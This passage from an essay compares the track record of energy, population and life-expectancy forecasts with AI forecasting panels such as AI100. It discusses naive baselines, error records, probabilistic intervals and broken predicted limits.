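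Kaack and colleagues also compared the central projections with simple alternatives. A forecast of no change beat the Reference case on 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because several long-running trends stopped during that decade. Extending a straight line through the previous seven years did significantly better on eight, but they had chosen seven years because it suited the test period.

The method fails if future errors are unlike past ones. Solar power, which was not among the 18 quantities, is a severe example. An 80% interval around the 2012 outlook's projection for 2021, using the 6% spread that the agency later published, would run from about 22 to 26 billion kilowatt-hours. The actual figure was 164 billion. Five errors may also be less informative than they appear, because one event, such as an oil embargo, can cause errors in several years' forecasts.

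Kaack and colleagues found that correcting projections for their typical direction of error usually made them worse. The same would have happened with solar power in 2018. By then, eight outlooks had made four-year solar projections that could be checked, and all eight were too low, by 45% on average. Adjusting the 2018 outlook for this would have raised its projection for 2021 from 159 to about 288 billion kilowatt-hours. But the agency had already improved its method, so the adjustment would have increased the error from 3% to 76%.

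### What AI panels could copy

The simplest habit to copy from energy forecasting is publishing numbers and keeping them easy to find. The energy agency's newest review replaces the old tables of errors with charts, but it includes a data file covering most of the agency's scenarios since 2005, so anyone can still calculate the errors. AI100 has also kept its reports available, but they contain few numbers to check.

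Comparing the panels' forecasts with a naive forecast would also help in judging them. For an event that has never happened, the naive forecast is that it still won't happen. The AI100 panel wrote more or less the same about machines with lasting goals, so its good score for 2021 is no better than the naive forecast's. The energy record suggests that a forecast of no change is often hard to beat but occasionally badly wrong, as it was for solar power.

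The record of past errors is the hardest part of the energy example to copy, because the AI panels did not make repeated numerical forecasts. The energy agency has issued an outlook almost every year, and a kilowatt-hour is the same unit in every edition. AI100 reports every five years. Even if each of its panels had forecast the same quantity ten years ahead, only one forecast could be scored by the end of 2026, and it would take about a century to score twenty.

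Forecasts of METR's time horizon could eventually supply such a record. Until then, forecasters could base the width of their intervals on the errors in the dated milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. That would be better than guessing, but those errors, like the ones in the solar projections, are not independent, because the same unexpected progress in language models affected many of the milestones.

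## What scored population projections show

Population is easier to forecast than energy because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are already alive. This helps forecasters get totals roughly right, but they do much worse on births, migration and the number of very old people.

A projection starts from simple accounting:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration.

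*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the standard method of population projection, the cohort-component method, which treats each age group and sex separately. If a country has a million women aged 20 to 24, and 99.7% of them will survive the next five years, it will have 997,000 women aged 25 to 29 at the end of that period, before counting migrants. The forecaster multiplies the number of women at each childbearing age by an assumed birth rate to get the number of babies, then repeats the calculation for the following five years.

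An error in the projected birth rate affects only the count of people not yet born. If 35 of every 100 people alive in twenty years will be born after the forecast, a forecaster who expects 20% too many of them will count 42 instead of 35, and the projected total will be only 7% too high.

### Good totals, worse parts

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared this with the best estimate then available, 6.06 billion, and found an error of 3.6%. UN projections for 2000 were all too high, by an average of 2.8%.

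Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) checked projections made since 1968 and found that most were within 1% or 2% of the latest estimates and none was off by more than 5%. The National Research Council had earlier estimated that the 1968 projection for 2000 was about 7% too high. The findings differ partly because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000 to about 6.15 billion, which is closer to the 1968 projection.

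Measuring error as a percentage of the total population is also lenient, because the world already had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and that part of the total took little forecasting. The 1968 projection overestimated the growth that followed by about a sixth. Assuming no growth would have been far worse, giving a total about 40% too low.

The National Research Council found larger errors for single countries and age groups:

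| What forecasters projected | Years ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Population of a country | 5 | 4.8% |
| Population of a country | 30 | 17% |
| Countries with at least 100 million people | 20 | 4% |
| Countries with under 1 million people | 20 | 19% |
| Children under 5, Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too high |
| People aged 80 and over, Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too low |

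Many of these errors cancel in the world total. A forecaster who fails to foresee a million people moving from Mexico to the United States overestimates Mexico's population and underestimates that of the United States by the same amount. Migration was especially hard to project, and forecasters got its direction right in only 60% of cases.

Forecasters often started from the wrong population, too. Nigeria's 1991 census led demographers to cut their estimates of its population by almost 30%. Errors in the starting figure explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10% in thirty-year projections, because by then mistakes about births, deaths and migration had accumulated.

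The demographer Nico Keilman (1998) judged the record less favourably than the world totals might suggest. He concluded that older forecasts for industrialised countries had been useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years ahead, and that more sophisticated methods had done little to improve accuracy.

### Birth rates that did not recover

Some of the largest errors have been in forecasts of fertility. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. In the early 1970s the UN expected the world's rate to fall to 3.3 by the late 1990s, but it fell to about 2.8. Errors were larger in Western countries in the 1970s, when some forecasts of birth rates were as much as 80% too high, according to Statistics Norway.

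South Korea is a more recent example. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) refitted the UN's fertility model using only data up to 2006, when South Korea's rate was about 1.1 children per woman. The model predicted a rise over the next fifteen years. By 2021 the rate had fallen to about 0.8, so the forecast was too high by more than a third. A neural network and a regression that Ciganda and colleagues built also predicted a rise. All three models made the same mistake for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

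The UN's model projected a rise because it moves very low fertility rates back towards a long-run level. With invented figures of 1.6 for that level and a gap that closes by a tenth each year, a country at 1.1 would rise to 1.15 after one year and 1.195 after two. Demographers first estimated this part of the model from 21 countries where fertility had already recovered, 19 of them in Europe, so their reference class in effect contained only recoveries. In East Asia, people were marrying later or not at all and, unlike many Europeans, seldom had children outside marriage.

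Even the European recoveries were mostly temporary. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had rates below 1.5. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5.

Extending each country's own trend produced a median error of 12.6% across 144 countries and territories, compared with 9.0% for the UN's model and 8.3% for the regression. Simple trends did well against experts in forecasting the cost of energy technologies, but they can't predict when a decline in birth rates will slow, as it eventually must.

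### The broken limits to life expectancy

The closest parallel to the AI100 panel's negative forecasts is in mortality research, where experts repeatedly said that life expectancy could not rise much further. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, collected the limits these experts proposed and compared them with actual life expectancy.

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest achievable death rate at each age. From these rates he calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, at a time when the American figure was about 57. He had no data for New Zealand, where life expectancy for non-Maori women had already exceeded his limit in 1921, at 65.93 years.

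S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues used similar methods in 1990. They wrote that, without major breakthroughs in controlling ageing itself, people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel found that the limits on life expectancy published from 1928 to 1990 lasted an average of five years, which is a very poor record for claims about what could never happen. The average leaves out some newer limits that nobody had yet passed, so it is not a fair estimate of how long a new limit would last.

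While experts were proposing limits to life expectancy, the record kept rising. In 1840 Swedish women had the world's highest life expectancy, a little over 45 years. By 2002 Japanese women held the record, at almost 85. The record rose by an average of nearly three months a year, and a straight line fits the whole period very closely.

Both limits came with conditions, but these don't excuse the forecasts. Dublin had assumed no "radical innovations" and might have attributed later gains to antibiotics, but New Zealand's women had passed his limit without them. Nobody had learned to control ageing by 1996 either. The experts had looked for improvements they could already imagine, found few, and treated this as evidence that few remained.

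The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel may have reasoned similarly in 2016. It observed that each AI application took years of specialised work. This was an obstacle for the methods of the time, but it was not evidence that later methods would face the same obstacle.

Oeppen and Vaupel thought false limits on life expectancy did practical harm, since governments use forecasts of it to plan pensions and health care. In 1997 Japan's official forecasters predicted that life expectancy for both sexes together would reach 82.95 years in 2050. Japan passed that figure in the early 2010s, nearly four decades ahead of the forecast.

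### Slower gains since 2002

Oeppen and Vaupel advised forecasters to assume that the long trend would continue, which would bring record life expectancy to 100 in about six decades. So far this looks too optimistic. The trend they extended reaches about 90 in 2024, but life expectancy for Japanese women that year was about 87.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and about 72 for women. By 2018–2019, just before the pandemic, the gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The leading regions slowed much less, which is evidence against a hard limit on life expectancy. Still, women in those regions gained only about a month and a half a year in the 2010s, half the rate of Oeppen and Vaupel's line.

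Forecasts for people born between 1939 and 2000 also show a slowdown in life expectancy gains. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, applied six methods to 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For those born later, the six methods forecast a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37% to 52% smaller.

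Andrade and colleagues tested five of these methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose life expectancy is now known. Some of the methods forecast too little progress, as earlier predicted limits on life expectancy had, but the errors were generally too small to account for the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown also comes from deaths before age five, which are already on record. Earlier generations gained many years because far fewer children died, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent.

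The experts who proposed limits were wrong, but that did not mean the trend would continue at the same speed. Similarly, the rapid growth of METR's time horizons for AI agents is a good reason to distrust a claim that agents will soon stop improving, but a weaker reason to expect the same doubling time in 2035.

### Projections with probabilities

For decades the UN published high and low variants alongside its main projection, without saying how likely the population was to fall between them. Researchers had been asking for probabilities since at least 1986. Adrian Raftery and colleagues published a method in 2012, and the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries on 11 July 2014, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014).

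The method simulates many possible futures for each country's fertility and life expectancy, then uses cohort-component accounting to calculate the population that results from each. With 1,000 simulations, the forecaster discards the 100 smallest and 100 largest populations, and the rest span the 80% prediction interval.

Researchers have tested such intervals by fitting the models to older data and comparing the results with later years.

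| Test | Quantity | Share inside the 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Total population five years ahead, countries with widespread HIV | 97% |
| 2018 | Fertility, existing UN method | 74.0% |
| 2018 | Fertility, allowing for errors in past data | 79.6% |
| 2026 | Fertility 11 to 15 years ahead, countries starting between 1.5 and 2.1 | About 63% |

The first result comes from *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016). Its 80% intervals were too wide, since they contained 97% of outcomes and missed only Swaziland's. For fertility, *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) improved the match by treating historical birth rates as uncertain, since many countries have poor records. The last row is from Ciganda and colleagues, who found that the UN model's intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes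 overall but did badly in this group, mostly because fertility fell further than the model allowed. Intervals can therefore perform well overall but still be too narrow for the countries where forecasts are most in doubt.

These tests are also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the models' designers knew roughly what had happened in the test years. The UN's 2014 projections cannot be scored over thirty years until 2044. Demographers may also need to change how they assess such projections. Keilman (2020) noted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Demographic Forecasts* that few of them knew the scoring rules statisticians had developed for this purpose.

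Changing forecasts of when the world's population will peak show how uncertain long-range projections remain. In 2019 the UN expected growth to continue beyond 2100. Three years later it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s, and its 2024 revision gave an 80% chance of a peak this century, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*. An August 2026 paper by two economists, reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), projects a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056.

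### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI panels could attach probabilities to their forecasts, as the UN now does, and also score each forecast separately, as demographers do with age groups. The AI100 panel's errors about self-driving cars and about software that reasons went in opposite directions, so averaging them would make the panel look more accurate than it was.

Just as demographers need a recent census to project a population, a panel needs to know what existing AI systems can do before it forecasts what they will do next. In 2016 this was hard to establish because there was no agreed measure of machine goals.

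But AI lacks the slow turnover that makes population totals predictable. The National Research Council, using World Bank projections from 1998, reported that about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050 and would make up a third of the world's population. AI companies replace their leading models within months. Almost every AI system in use in 2036 has yet to be built, so a large stock of old systems won't dilute a forecaster's mistakes about new ones. Data centres under construction give some idea of how much computing power will be available in the next few years, but not of what companies will do with it.

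Errors also can't cancel out in a forecast that no machine of a certain kind will exist. A world population projection can be accurate even if its figure for New Zealand is badly wrong, but one country exceeding Dublin's limit on life expectancy was enough to disprove it. Similarly, one company could disprove the AI100 panel's forecast about machine goals by building a single system.
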